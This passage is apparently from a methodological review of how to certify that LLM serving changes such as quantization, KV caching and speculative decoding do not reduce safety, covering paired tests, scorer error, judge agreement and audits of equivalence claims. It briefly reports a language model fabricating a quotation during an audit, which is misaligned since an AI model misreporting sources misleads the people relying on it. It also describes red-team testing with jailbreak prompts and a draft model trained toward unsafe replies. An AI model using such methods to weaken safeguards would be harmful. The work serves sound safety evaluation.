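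That argument is persuasive for a single result with a published interval, because the interval already shows which losses the data rule out. A planned MDE is still worth printing beside it, because the operator set it before seeing the data and can't adjust it to suit the outcome. The MDE shows whether the evaluation had a good chance of finding a loss that matters. An operator who ran 1,000 prompts and planned for 10 percent discordance could report the inconclusive change this way: "The test had 80 percent power to detect a difference of 2.8 points. The 90 percent interval runs from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 3.4."

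### Repeated and related prompts

Every formula so far assumes that the prompts are independent. When an evaluation includes repeats or close variants, a standard correction divides the total number of results by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of results in each group of related ones and ρ is the intraclass correlation. ρ is 0 if results in the same group are no more alike than results in different groups, and 1 if they are identical. In a paired design, the results are the changes, scored 1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 for no change, so similar prompts need no correction if the serving change affects each of them independently.

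An evaluator might run 100 prompts ten times each under each serving state, sampling tokens at random. If ρ, the correlation between paired results from the same prompt, is 0.5, the 1,000 paired results give as much information as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182, independent ones. Running each prompt a thousand times would raise this only to about 200. If decoding is fully repeatable, ρ is 1 and the repeats add no information.

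Singh gives the reason in an appendix on tests that draw several answers to each prompt. The variance has two parts. One comes from real differences between prompts in how the compressed model's chance of success has changed, and the other comes from random variation in the answers. Drawing more answers per prompt reduces only the second part. An evaluator therefore has to choose both the number of prompts and the number of answers per prompt, and the tables of required counts cover only the number of prompts.

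Clusters of related prompts are a more common problem, because developers often build safety tests by putting many harmful requests into a few templates. Suppose 1,000 requests come from 50 templates with 20 requests each, and ρ is 0.2. They provide about as much information as 208 independent requests. With 5 percent discordance, the MDE is 4.3 points, compared with 2.0 for 1,000 independent requests.

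Correcting for clustering can also reverse the verdict. Suppose those 1,000 requests produce 30 losses and 20 gains, a net loss of 1 point, and the margin is 3 points. If the evaluator ignores the templates, the 90 percent interval ends at a loss of 2.2 points and the change passes. With the correction, the interval ends at a loss of 3.5 points and the change fails.

The evaluator doesn't have to estimate ρ after the data are collected. If the templates have equal numbers of requests, the evaluator can calculate the net difference for each template and get the standard error from the spread of those 50 values. The evaluator can also use a bootstrap that resamples whole templates instead of single requests. Both methods need a fair number of templates. With only five, neither gives a reliable interval, however many requests each template contains.

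Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that MMLU's grouping of questions into 57 subjects violates their assumption that the questions are independent, but they didn't correct for it. They handle dependence between comparisons well. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.8 points in all eight comparisons on their two 7-billion-parameter models. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of all eight showing a fall by chance would be 1 in 256. But each model supplied four of them, so Zhuang and colleagues treat the evidence as weaker than that probability implies.

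Whether templates or subjects call for a correction also depends on what the operator claims. If the certificate covers only requests written in those 50 templates, the templates are not a sample of anything larger, and the evaluator can analyse each template's requests separately and combine the results. If it covers harmful requests in general, the 50 templates are a sample of the ways a user might ask, and the operator has to plan how many templates to include as well as how many requests.

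## Whether the evaluation can register a safety change

All the calculations so far treat each score as correct. In practice, a program or another language model classifies each reply as safe or unsafe, and it makes mistakes. These mistakes usually make differences look smaller, which hinders a researcher who is looking for one but can help an operator who is trying to show equivalence, because a loss of safety that looks smaller is more likely to fall within the margin.

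### How scoring errors shrink a loss

Let s be the scorer's sensitivity, the share of unsafe replies that it marks unsafe, and let t be its specificity, the share of safe replies that it marks safe. If a fraction u of the replies is truly unsafe, the scorer correctly marks s × u of all replies unsafe and wrongly marks another (1 − t) × (1 − u). Adding these gives:

observed unsafe rate = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1) × u

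If s and t are the same under the old and new serving states, the term 1 − t cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other:

observed difference = (s + t − 1) × true difference

The factor is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that guesses without reading the reply. With a guessing scorer, the evaluation will show no difference on average, however large the true loss of safety.

Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 500 of 10,000 harmful requests under the old state and 900 under the new one, a safety loss of 4 percentage points. The scorer flags 60 percent of unsafe replies and 2 percent of safe ones.

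| | Truly unsafe | Caught | Safe but flagged | Scored unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old state | 500 | 300 | 190 | 490 |
| New state | 900 | 540 | 182 | 722 |

The scored difference is 232 replies, or 2.3 points, which is below a 3-point margin. The scored total for the old state is close to the true total because the scorer missed 200 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 190 safe ones. An evaluator who checked only the overall rate would think the scorer was accurate.

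Random scoring errors also create discordant pairs, because the scorer may get one reply to a prompt right and the other wrong. If the 400 new unsafe replies are the only real changes and the scorer's errors are independent, the discordance rate rises from 4 percent to 8.4 percent. That widens the confidence interval and makes the change harder to certify. But the interval narrows again as the evaluator adds prompts, while the shrinkage stays the same. Here is how often this change, with its true loss of 4 points, would pass a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin:

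| Harmful requests | Perfect scorer | Scorer with 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | under 1% | 18% |
| 10,000 | under 1% | 76% |
| 50,000 | under 1% | over 99% |

The nominal risk of a false certificate is 5 percent in every row. With an inaccurate scorer, a larger evaluation makes a false certificate more likely.

Singh gives a general formula for the noise a judge adds. If the judge's errors have variance σ² and its errors on the two replies to a prompt have correlation ρ, judging adds 2σ²(1 − ρ) to the variance of each prompt's score difference. When the two replies are identical and the judge always scores the same text the same way, ρ is 1 and the judge adds no noise. Some judges are partly random and can give the same text different scores, so an evaluator should score identical replies only once.

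To correct for the shrinkage, the operator can multiply the margin by s + t − 1. In the example, the 3-point margin becomes 1.74 points, so the observed loss of 2.3 points fails. To estimate s and t, the evaluator has to have people read a random sample of replies without seeing the scorer's verdicts. Reading only the flagged replies would not reveal the unsafe ones the scorer missed. At an unsafe rate of 7 percent, people have to read about 1,400 replies to find 100 unsafe ones. If the scorer caught 60 of those 100, the 95 percent Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 50 to 69 percent. A cautious operator would use 50 percent, which reduces the margin to about 1.4 points.

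The formula fails if the serving change alters how often the scorer is wrong. Suppose the scorer never flags a safe reply, but its sensitivity falls from 80 percent to 50 percent because harmful answers ramble more under the new state. It then flags 400 of the 500 unsafe replies under the old state and 450 of the 900 under the new one, so a 4-point loss appears as half a point. The error can also exaggerate a change. In the cache-deletion experiment described earlier, a keyword scorer recorded a 17.5-point fall in refusals while a harm classifier recorded no change. The evaluator should therefore measure s and t separately under each serving state.

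### Agreement between judges

Checking a judge against people is slow, so evaluators often check it against another judge. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). It is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Kadadekar's *Measurement-Validity Substrate and the Inference-Flag Safety Null Line* reports a kappa of 0.69 between two general-purpose models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, used as judges on 12,809 replies. The prompts were a mixture of harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), questions about social bias and factual questions. In Kadadekar's *Technical Report 149*, the same two judges had a kappa of 0.83 on 7,557 replies to four standard batteries (published sets of test prompts).

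Kadadekar's rule is to trust a single judge if kappa is at least 0.70, take a majority vote of three or more judges if it is between 0.40 and 0.70, and distrust the labels if it is below 0.40. Kappa for the mixed prompts is just under 0.70, but its confidence interval runs from 0.682 to 0.701, so the data don't show whether a single judge is enough or a majority vote is needed.

A high kappa also doesn't show that the judges are right. If two judges both miss the same 40 of 100 unsafe replies and agree about everything else, kappa is 1 but each judge's sensitivity is only 60 percent. Kadadekar attributes the higher agreement on the standard batteries to the many clear refusals, which are easy to score. On JailbreakBench, one of these batteries, kappa was 1.0, but the models had refused every request. That result shows that both judges recognise a refusal, but gives no evidence about how they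 would score the harmful answers that a damaging serving change could produce.

Kadadekar also tried two models built to detect harmful content, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B. They disagreed with the general-purpose judges more often than chance would produce, with kappas from −0.13 to −0.26. According to Kadadekar, this is because the specialists score the harm in the prompt and reply together, whereas the general-purpose judges score whether the reply is a refusal. A specialist may therefore flag a polite refusal because the request was about bombs. Unrelated scores would give kappas near zero, so the negative values don't fit Kadadekar's description of the two kinds of score as "orthogonal". The specialists' kappa with each other was 0.21, below Kadadekar's cut-off of 0.40.

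A judge whose scores depend mainly on the prompt is especially misleading in a paired design. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the judge will usually give them the same score, and the evaluation will find few changes however much the new serving state changed the replies.

### The same replies with different scores

Simple scoring programs can be just as inaccurate. Singh scored the same Qwen2.5-1.5B replies to the GSM8K mathematics problems with the test's two answer filters, which are rules for finding the final answer in a reply. Accuracy was 23.2 percent with the strict filter and 56.6 percent with the flexible one. The strict filter rejected 617 of 1,000 replies, more than half of them correct, because it didn't accept a dollar sign before the number.

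In a smaller test on 200 of the problems, switching filters changed 45.5 percent of the scores, all from right to wrong. Quantizing the model changed 28.7 percent on average, and moving the worked examples into separate conversation turns changed 24 percent. An operator who updates the evaluation software and the serving state at the same time could therefore mistake one effect for the other.

Using the strict filter for both serving states avoids that mistake but still understates any loss in accuracy. If the flexible filter is right, the strict one marks only about 41 percent of correct answers as correct, so a real 4-point fall in accuracy would appear as a fall of about 1.6 points. A change that only made the model drop the dollar sign would look like a large improvement.

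*Same Request, Different Answer* describes a similar fault in its own first analysis. The scorer accepted only the answer format the prompt asked for, so it marked 13 to 37 percent of replies wrong for their format alone. This made the number of changed scores about four times too high and reversed the quantized versions' apparent accuracy ranking. The researchers had stored every reply, so they could rescore them without rerunning the model.

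### Scores that change by themselves

Even a perfect scorer will record some changes that the new serving state didn't cause. Kübler and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which changes that are lossless in theory shifted the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9 percent. Evaluators can run the old serving state a second time, called a baseline repeat, to measure how often scores change without a change in serving state, but the measured rate depends heavily on how they run the repeat.

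*Same Request, Different Answer* isolated the effect of prefix caching by using greedy decoding and sending one request at a time, which ruled out effects from random sampling and batching. With caching off, ten combinations of model, weight format and serving program each completed 80 multi-step tasks twice, and all 277,280 tokens and their probabilities matched between runs. Turning caching on changed what the model did in many tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cached run differed from the uncached one in 37.4 percent of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5 percent with 4-bit weights.

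Caching disturbed the gap between the top two candidate tokens 4.9 times as much with 3-bit weights as with 16-bit ones, while quantization hardly increased the number of near-ties. When the researchers converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format and ran them with the 16-bit code, only 33.4 percent of tasks diverged. Most of the extra instability therefore came from the code that handles quantized weights, not from the rounding. Quantizing a model may make its replies more sensitive to caching, and repeats of the old state alone wouldn't show this, so the evaluator needs repeats of both states.

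Earlier requests to a server can also affect the results. One of the serving programs, llama.cpp, keeps a second store of past conversations by default. Two cached runs in a row differed in 1 of 80 tasks with that store off and in 31 of 80 with it on. With an uncached run between them, the number rose to 62. The study therefore warns against comparing two models at different times on a shared server, because other users' requests may have affected the results. If the evaluator tests the old state on an idle server and the new one on a busy server, batch size changes along with the serving state. Kadadekar's batch study found that batch size alone can change some refusals. Both states should therefore get the same prompts in the same order, under similar traffic.

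The text of a reply changes much more often than its score. On single mathematics problems, caching altered 3.5 percent of the replies with 16-bit weights and more than 40 percent with quantized weights. But across 1,300 comparisons, only 20 answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. The cached run was right in 13 of those cases and the uncached run in seven. Overall, caching raised the score by 0.46 points, with a 95 percent interval of −0.15 to 1.15.

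Repeating the baseline unchanged can give false reassurance. In *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, Lorup (2026) stopped a 14-billion-parameter model partway through its answers to 200 science questions. The model then continued from either the KV cache it had built token by token or a cache rebuilt from the same tokens in a single pass. Exact duplicates of each version always matched, but in BF16 the two versions continued differently on 166 of the 200 questions. Twenty scores changed, 11 in one direction and 9 in the other. With 32-bit numbers, every continuation matched.

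Lorup then swapped the caches between runs. In all 24 cases tested on the original model and all 43 on a later version, the continuation matched the run the cache came from, not the run it was moved into. The duplicates had shown that each computation was repeatable, but not that a slightly different computation would give the same reply. To measure how far harmless rounding moves the scores, an evaluator should also run the old state with a change that would make no difference in exact arithmetic, such as a different batch size.

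Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared ordinary generation, which uses a cache, with generation that recomputes everything at each token. The text differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs. The cached version was also more accurate in eight of nine conditions, which suggests that caching changes answers in a consistent direction. The accuracy finding deserves little weight, however. Accuracy was below 7 percent in every condition, and a limit of 128 tokens cut some replies off. The study didn't repeat either version as a control, and its measure of the distance between the two versions' token probabilities averages more than 10 in one table and about 0.11 in another. Lorup and *Same Request, Different Answer* both ran repeats, and neither found a consistent direction.

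Some engineers accept a serving change if its outputs differ from the baseline's no more than repeated baseline runs differ from each other. *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU* (2026) tested a system that stores caches on other machines, using six long texts that each contained a hidden random code. The model read each text twice without a stored cache and twice with one. It found the code all 24 times, and the cached answers differed from the uncached ones no more than the two uncached answers differed from each other.

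Running the control was sensible, but "no more than the repeats" is a poor rule for a certificate, because a server whose repeats vary more will pass more easily. Six texts are also far too few. Even if none of their scores change, the true discordance rate could still be 39 percent.

### Pairing replies when sampling is random

Most public services pick tokens partly at random, and a greedy evaluation can miss a loss of safety that affects their users. Suppose the chance of an unsafe reply to a certain request rises from 1 percent to 5 percent. Greedy decoding may produce the same refusal both times, so the score doesn't change. But someone who sends the request to the service 20 times has an 18 percent chance of getting at least one unsafe reply before the change and a 64 percent chance after it. The evaluation should therefore use the same sampling settings as the service.

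With random sampling, a single reply to a prompt is a noisy measure of the model's behavior in either state. The evaluator can instead draw several replies per prompt in each state and average their scores for each prompt. The standard error of the net difference is then the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences between these averages, divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

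Suppose an operator has 500 prompts, each with a 10 percent chance of an unsafe reply under both states. With one reply per state, the two scores will differ by chance on 18 percent of the prompts, and the 90 percent interval extends 3.1 points on either side of the estimate. The operator couldn't certify a 3-point margin even if the observed difference were zero. With ten replies per state, the interval extends only 1 point either way. The extra replies narrow the interval this much because all the variation in this example comes from sampling.

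The evaluator can also use the same random seeds for both states. Singh notes that this can partly cancel the sampling errors on the two sides, but says the evaluator should declare it as a design choice and not assume it works. The benefit may be small for long replies, because the matching random numbers apply to different text once the replies diverge.

### Tests that every model passes

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that even a damaged model would get a perfect score. Suppose an evaluator sends 299 blunt requests, such as one for instructions to build a bomb, and the model refuses all of them under both the old and new serving states. By the exact calculation given earlier, this rules out a loss of 1 point, but only for blunt requests. The same change could have cut refusals of disguised requests from 80 percent to 60 percent. In *Technical Report 149*, Kadadekar acknowledges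 that the two batteries on which the models refused everything had "zero discriminating power".

A test can also be too hard, because a prompt that already gets an unsafe reply before the change can't show a loss of safety after it. *Same Request, Different Answer* drew no conclusion about whether caching affected success on multi-step tasks, because its models completed only 1 to 19 percent of them.

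The evaluation should include requests that the old state refuses only some of the time, because a small amount of damage is most likely to show up there. The evaluator should choose these requests using a separate run. If they were chosen because the old state refused them in the run used for the comparison, the new state could only match it or do worse, and ordinary variation would look like a loss of safety. Results on these requests should go in a separate table, because the requests don't represent the mix that the certificate covers.

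Drug regulators worry about the same problem. ICH E10, the guideline on control groups, requires a non-inferiority trial to have "assay sensitivity", the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If two drugs do equally well in a trial, both may have worked, or neither may have. Badly run trials, such as those in which patients forget their pills, also make two drugs look alike. One solution is to add a third group of patients who take a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a difference.

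A positive control checks whether a safety evaluation can detect a loss of safety. The evaluator runs a third configuration, known to damage safety, on the same prompts with the same scorer, and this configuration should fail. With 1,000 requests and a discordance rate of 8 percent, the 90 percent interval extends about 1.5 points on either side of the estimated difference. If the control truly lowers the safe-response rate by 6 points, the interval should therefore run from a loss of roughly 4.5 points to one of 7.5, clearly above a 3-point margin.

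The control should be only slightly less safe than the margin allows. If it is so badly damaged that it produces nonsense, detecting it shows only that the evaluation can register severe damage. The evaluation might miss even that if the scorer marks nonsense as safe. The evaluator also needs independent evidence that the control is less safe, such as judgments from people who have read its replies. The cache-deletion experiment would be a doubtful control because its two scorers disagreed about whether anything had gone wrong.

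The evaluator can also test the scorer separately by taking 1,000 replies from the old state, replacing 40 of the refusals with answers that people have judged harmful, and scoring the set again. The true loss is exactly 4 points, so a scored loss of 2.3 points would reveal the shrinkage in the earlier example. This checks the scorer but not the prompts, because the evaluator inserted the harmful answers. To check whether the prompts are hard enough to expose damage, the evaluator has to run them on a damaged configuration. If that configuration also passes, the operator can't certify the new serving state, even if the new state's confidence interval is narrow.

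## What published equivalence claims report

Companies and researchers who release a compressed model, one with quantized weights or some weights removed, usually say it performs about as well as the original. In August 2026, Singh published a study of the evidence behind such claims. The study covers tests of knowledge and reasoning, not safety, but an operator who says a serving change leaves safety unaffected is making the same kind of claim.

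### Equal accuracy, different answers

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after compression. The flip rate is the same as the discordance rate. Across six quantization schemes and seven tests, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped. Only one scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused almost no flips.

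Gains and losses in right answers nearly balance, which is odd because on a four-option question any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues found that the top two options were closer in probability when the model's answer was wrong, so rounding errors swapped them more easily. In a 4-bit version of Llama-2 70B, 5.0 percent of the right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2 percent of the wrong ones.

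Suppose the original model gets 650 of 1,000 questions right. At those rates, about 33 right answers become wrong and 46 wrong answers change. If a third of those 46 become right, there are 15 gains, and accuracy falls by about 1.7 points. Dutta and colleagues report that usually more than a third of changed wrong answers become right, which brings the number of gains closer to the number of losses.

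On a safety test, fewer gains are available to offset losses. If a model refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, at most ten responses can change from unsafe to safe. A serving change that flipped only 3 percent of the refusals would make about 30 responses unsafe, so the refusal rate would fall by at least 2 percentage points.

Later compression studies have adopted the measure. One of them, *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), also cites work that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarts and batch changes. This count is a better estimate of how many flips quantization adds.

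### 1,707 public comparisons

Singh looked for flips in records that others had already published. Each comparison matches an original model with a compressed version, question by question, on one test or one subject within a test. An archive of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, contains the records for 1,398 comparisons, all of compressed versions that volunteers made from 2023 models. Another 309 come from the software company Red Hat's own evaluations of quantized Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

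Singh started with 2,055 candidate comparisons and dropped 248. Of these, 179 had no results file and 33 used graded scores instead of right and wrong. In the other 36, the two versions of the model had answered entirely different questions, which nobody could have seen from the leaderboard's accuracy figures. About 100 more were excluded because Singh had seen results for those models before writing the analysis plan.

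An earlier version of the dataset had only 1,155 comparisons. Working from the plan, Singh rewrote the analysis for ten comparisons, and all 262 figures matched. But the rewrite also showed that the original code had wrongly discarded hundreds of other comparisons, including some of models that were later re-evaluated. Restoring them raised the share of leaderboard comparisons with a detectable difference from 17.5 to 26.5 percent.

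| | Leaderboard archive | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median discordance rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net difference, in either direction | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within 2 points (TOST) | 68 (4.9%) | 53 (17.2%) |
| Detectably different (McNemar) | 371 (26.5%) | 19 (6.1%) |
| Neither | 967 (69.2%) | 240 (77.7%) |

The last three rows add up to slightly more than the total because 11 comparisons both passed the equivalence test and showed a significant difference, as in the earlier example with ten losses and one gain.

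Across all 1,707 comparisons, the median discordance rate was 12 percent, about five times the median net difference of 2.2 points. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but scores on individual items still changed in 128 of them. The median discordance rate across all 145 was 7.2 percent.

Singh emphasizes that the discordance rate is 5.2 times the net difference in both sets of records, and concludes that newer compression methods hide the same multiple of change as older ones. This is doubtful because the ratio depends on the number of questions. If compression has no net effect, any net difference is sampling error, which shrinks as the test gets longer, while the discordance rate stays the same. With 4.8 percent discordance and 250 questions, the size of one of Red Hat's comparisons, sampling error alone would produce a median net difference of about 0.9 points, which matches the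 Red Hat records. With 25,000 questions, the ratio would be about 50.

The comparisons in the "neither" row, which Singh calls a gray zone, show neither that accuracy changed nor that any change was smaller than 2 points. Many were too small to show either. With 250 questions and 4.8 percent discordance, the 90 percent interval extends 2.3 points on either side of the estimate, so the comparison would fail a 2-point equivalence test even if losses and gains were equal. Its minimum detectable effect would be 3.9 points. A compressed model in this group may be as accurate as the original or a few points worse.

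The 19 detectable differences in Red Hat's records are weak evidence of damage. At a 5 percent cut-off, up to 15 of the 309 comparisons would be significant by chance even if compression had no net effect.

All these shares describe what people happened to publish, so they don't measure how often quantization in general harms a model. A model is in the leaderboard archive only if someone submitted both versions, and Red Hat was testing its own products.

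### Sixteen claims and no declared margin

Following a plan fixed in advance, Singh then audited published claims of equivalence in papers on compression methods, official pages for quantized models, and documentation and blog posts about serving software. Singh counted any statement, in prose or a table caption, that a compressed model's benchmark results were the same as the original's or negligibly different. This included wording such as "near-lossless" or "matches" and statements that the model kept at least 98 percent of its original score. Singh found 17 claims: seven in papers, seven on model pages or in company announcements, and three in vendors' documents.

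Singh had used a language model to extract the 17 claims, and one of them was not real. The sentence recorded for a Red Hat version of Qwen2.5-7B was not on the page. The language model had made up the quotation from a number in a table. Singh removed that claim, which left 16.

The mistake exposes two weaknesses in the audit. Singh ran the extraction in two separate sessions of one model and settled the differences by hand, but both sessions can misread a source in the same way, and no second person checked the results. The rule also depends on wording. Red Hat's page for the Qwen model has the same kind of results table as five other pages in the audit, so a reader would take it as the same claim, but the audit can't count it because no sentence on the page compares the two versions.

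None of the 16 sources declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". The other six gave numbers, but these were all results, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept. Singh searched the full text of every source for anything resembling a margin, and the closest match was a vendor's remark that "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact".

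No source released question-by-question results for the tests its claim relied on, though three Red Hat pages released them for other tests. This is the audit's most useful finding, because it doesn't depend on a choice of margin or an estimated discordance rate. Without those results, nobody outside the company can count the losses and gains or run a paired test. A file of results for a few thousand questions would take up a few megabytes.

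Five of the claims lacked the information for a numerical check:

- The paper on LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method, and Meta's announcement of quantized Llama models gave their main evidence only as a chart.
- vLLM's guide to FP8 weights and activations reported a score on 250 questions but none for the original model.
- The vLLM article that recommends FP8 caches as a default reported a difference of 0.7 points but no score for the original model outside a figure.
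- The paper on AWQ, a 4-bit method, made its claim about image captions, which receive graded scores, so the formulas for right and wrong answers don't apply.

### Why the count of small evaluations changed

For the other 11 claims, Singh checked whether the evaluation had enough questions to certify equivalence within 2 points. No source gave its discordance rate, so Singh estimated each one from the most similar of the 1,707 comparisons. Ten evaluations had enough questions. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, another 4-bit method, used 1,838 questions, but Singh's formula required 2,010. Four of the ten pooled 42,701 questions from several tests, which is plenty for an overall average but may not be enough for each test.

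Singh had earlier reported that four evaluations were too small. The plan called for a 2-point margin, and also for the claim's own margin "when it states one". No claim stated one, but Singh had used the largest accuracy difference in each source as if it were a margin. For example, one Red Hat page reported 68.69 for the quantized model and 68.54 for the original, so Singh tested it against a margin of 0.15 points. That would require about 370,000 questions, nearly 13 times as many as Red Hat had run.

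This reading first gave five small evaluations, then four out of 12 after Singh ruled that the AWQ claim couldn't be scored. Singh withdrew that figure in an amendment of 31 July 2026 because a measured difference is a result, not a tolerance the publisher chose. With a 2-point margin for every claim, the count fell to one of 11. Singh made this correction after seeing the results, which would normally be suspicious, but it removed most of the study's headline finding.

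The GPTQ paper's evaluation was too small for a two-sided claim across the whole range of discordance rates that Singh considered. With the correct multiplier for TOST, it needed about 2,780 questions at the estimated rate of 13 percent, and about 1,890 even at the lower quartile of the comparisons behind that estimate. The other ten evaluations still had enough questions. Singh describes the case against the GPTQ paper as unstable because it disappears if the true rate was below 11.9 percent, but Singh's formula uses a multiplier that is too low for TOST, as explained earlier.

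Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and the GPTQ paper may well be right about its models. Even an evaluation with enough questions can fail an equivalence test.

### A different calibration sample

GPTQ and AWQ both run a sample of ordinary text through the model to decide how to round its weights. Singh tested whether the choice of this calibration sample affects which method performs better. The experiment used four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and two tests, MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,000 questions). For each model, Singh drew five random samples of web text, each with 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, and used the same samples for both methods.

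In five of the eight combinations of model and test, the ranking depended on the sample. Here is GPTQ's lead over AWQ in those five, in percentage points, with a minus sign where AWQ was ahead:

| Model and test | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | −2.9 | −1.4 | 1.2 | −2.8 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | −1.6 | −2.7 | −4.7 | 1.8 | −1.4 |
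| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 2.1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 2.2 | 1.6 | −2.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 2.3 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −3.6 | −3.4 |

Singh's plan required at least three reversals to support the hypothesis, and the result met that requirement. The two reversals on MMLU are the most convincing because the standard error of each difference is only about 0.4 points. On GSM8K it is about 1.4 points, so a half-point lead for AWQ is weak evidence of a real difference. Singh also says that the result rests mainly on MMLU.

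Averaging over the five samples gave more stable rankings. In six of the eight combinations, the method with the higher average stayed ahead in more than 95 percent of bootstrap resamples. Singh also cites Paglieri and colleagues, who found that newer models are barely sensitive to calibration text. The two findings are compatible because a small effect on each method can reverse the order of two methods that are close.

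*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports that, in vision models, the 8-bit versions that kept their accuracy still differed from the original on 2.4 to 4.1 percent of decisions. Two versions built from different calibration samples disagreed with each other about as often.

A certificate therefore covers one particular set of quantized weights, not every version made with the same method. If an operator quantizes the model again with new calibration text, the new version needs its own evaluation, even though its name and bit width are the same.

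### A reporting standard, and the missing audit of safety claims

A limited search found no comparable audit of claims that compression leaves safety unchanged, though one may exist. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that developers evaluate safety at full precision, assume the result holds for the compressed version, and rarely check again. The paper is a commentary and does not count what developers report. Singh's figures can't substitute for an audit of safety claims, because people who publish those claims may disclose more or less than the 16 sources did.

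Singh proposes a standard of five lines for any claim that two models are equivalent:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the discordance rate next to the net difference.
4. Give the number of questions used and the number required.
5. Release the result for every question.

An operator could apply the first four lines to a safety claim unchanged. The fifth needs more thought, because replies to harmful requests may include working instructions for causing harm. The operator could instead publish an identifier for each prompt with its two scores. Outsiders could then recount the losses and gains and rerun the test, but someone independent would still need to see the replies to check whether the scorer had judged them correctly.

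## Experiments that reported no safety change

In 2026 Kadadekar, an independent researcher, tested in a series of paired experiments whether speculative decoding, an FP8 cache or a larger batch makes a model less safe, and reported little or no change in each case. The speculative decoding study is a preprint prepared for NeurIPS. The FP8 studies are Technical Reports 145, 149 and 152, which Kadadekar self-published.

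*Standardized Safety Battery* (Kadadekar, 2026) describes the FP8 studies as parts of a five-layer protocol for certifying serving changes. The first layer checks whether the judges agree well enough for their labels to be reliable. The FP8 cache is the worked example, and separate studies are meant to add standard test sets, long contexts, larger models and combinations of serving settings.

The results so far cover a narrow range of conditions. Most of the models have 1 to 4 billion parameters, and all ran under vLLM, mostly on a laptop GPU with greedy decoding. In the first two FP8 studies, replies stopped at 256 tokens, and the longest contexts had about 2,000 tokens of padding. Those tests would not have detected a fault like the one on Hopper chips, which ruined retrieval in texts of 128,000 tokens.

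### Speculative decoding with a hostile draft model

Speculative decoding raises the worry that a draft model with poor safety training might steer the large model into an unsafe reply. Kadadekar tested three pairs of models: Llama-3.2 3B with a 1B draft, Qwen2.5 3B with a 1.5B draft, and Qwen2.5 1.5B with a 0.5B draft. Kadadekar compared each pair's replies to 953 prompts with those of the large model alone. Of these, 468 prompts test safety: 100 blunt harmful requests from AdvBench, 120 jailbreaks, 198 questions about social bias and 50 about common falsehoods. The other 485 are general-knowledge and science questions.

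Under the strict acceptance rule, 2,592 of the 2,859 replies matched the large model's replies exactly. Kadadekar attributes the differences in the other 267 to rounding. Ten of those 267 received a different safety score, and one changed between right and wrong. Under a looser rule called typical acceptance, two to four scores changed for each pair of models, and the McNemar p-values were 1.0, 0.5 and 0.625. With so few changes, a p-value of 0.5 means two changes in the same direction, and 0.625 means three in one direction and one in the other.

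Kadadekar then made the draft model hostile by training the 1B Llama draft further on pairs of replies that people had ranked for harmlessness, with the rankings reversed so that it learned to prefer the worse reply. On its own, the original draft refused 93 percent of a set of harmful requests, and the hostile one refused 2 percent. The 3B model still produced exactly the same text with either draft in all 4,006 replies. In theory, a bad draft should affect only speed under greedy decoding, and as Kadadekar says, the experiment confirms that the code behaves this way.

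The study is smaller than it looks from its sample counts. Its main set of 16,783 "paired samples" includes 4,765 replies from models running alone, two of them draft models. Another 6,300 come from running 420 of the prompts at five draft lengths on each pair of models. Kadadekar later added 48,072 replies, but half of these came from repeating the runs with two other random seeds. Greedy decoding doesn't use random numbers, so the repeats matched exactly and provided no information about new prompts. A further 4,006 came from a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter draft. Kadadekar didn't run the large model alone for comparison, and rightly doesn't count these replies as evidence of equivalence.

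The result doesn't justify Kadadekar's suggestion that operators can skip a separate safety check when they turn on speculative decoding with greedy decoding. The main danger under greedy decoding is faulty code, as in the two public implementations described earlier, and a clean result on one version of vLLM can't rule out a bug in another program or a later version. Most public services also sample tokens at random, and Kadadekar acknowledges that the concern about the draft's influence is greatest there.

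### A stated sensitivity that ignores pairing

Kadadekar gives the minimum detectable effect for each pair of models as 7.4 to 8.3 points. Such large values are hard to reconcile with two to four changed scores in 953, because a loss of 7.4 points would change at least 70 scores. The values fit the formula for separate samples, 2.80 × √(2r(1 − r)/n), where r is the safe-response rate and n is the number of prompts in each run. With n = 468, the formula gives 7.4 points if r is 79 percent and 8.3 points if r is 71 percent, and the models' rates are around this range.

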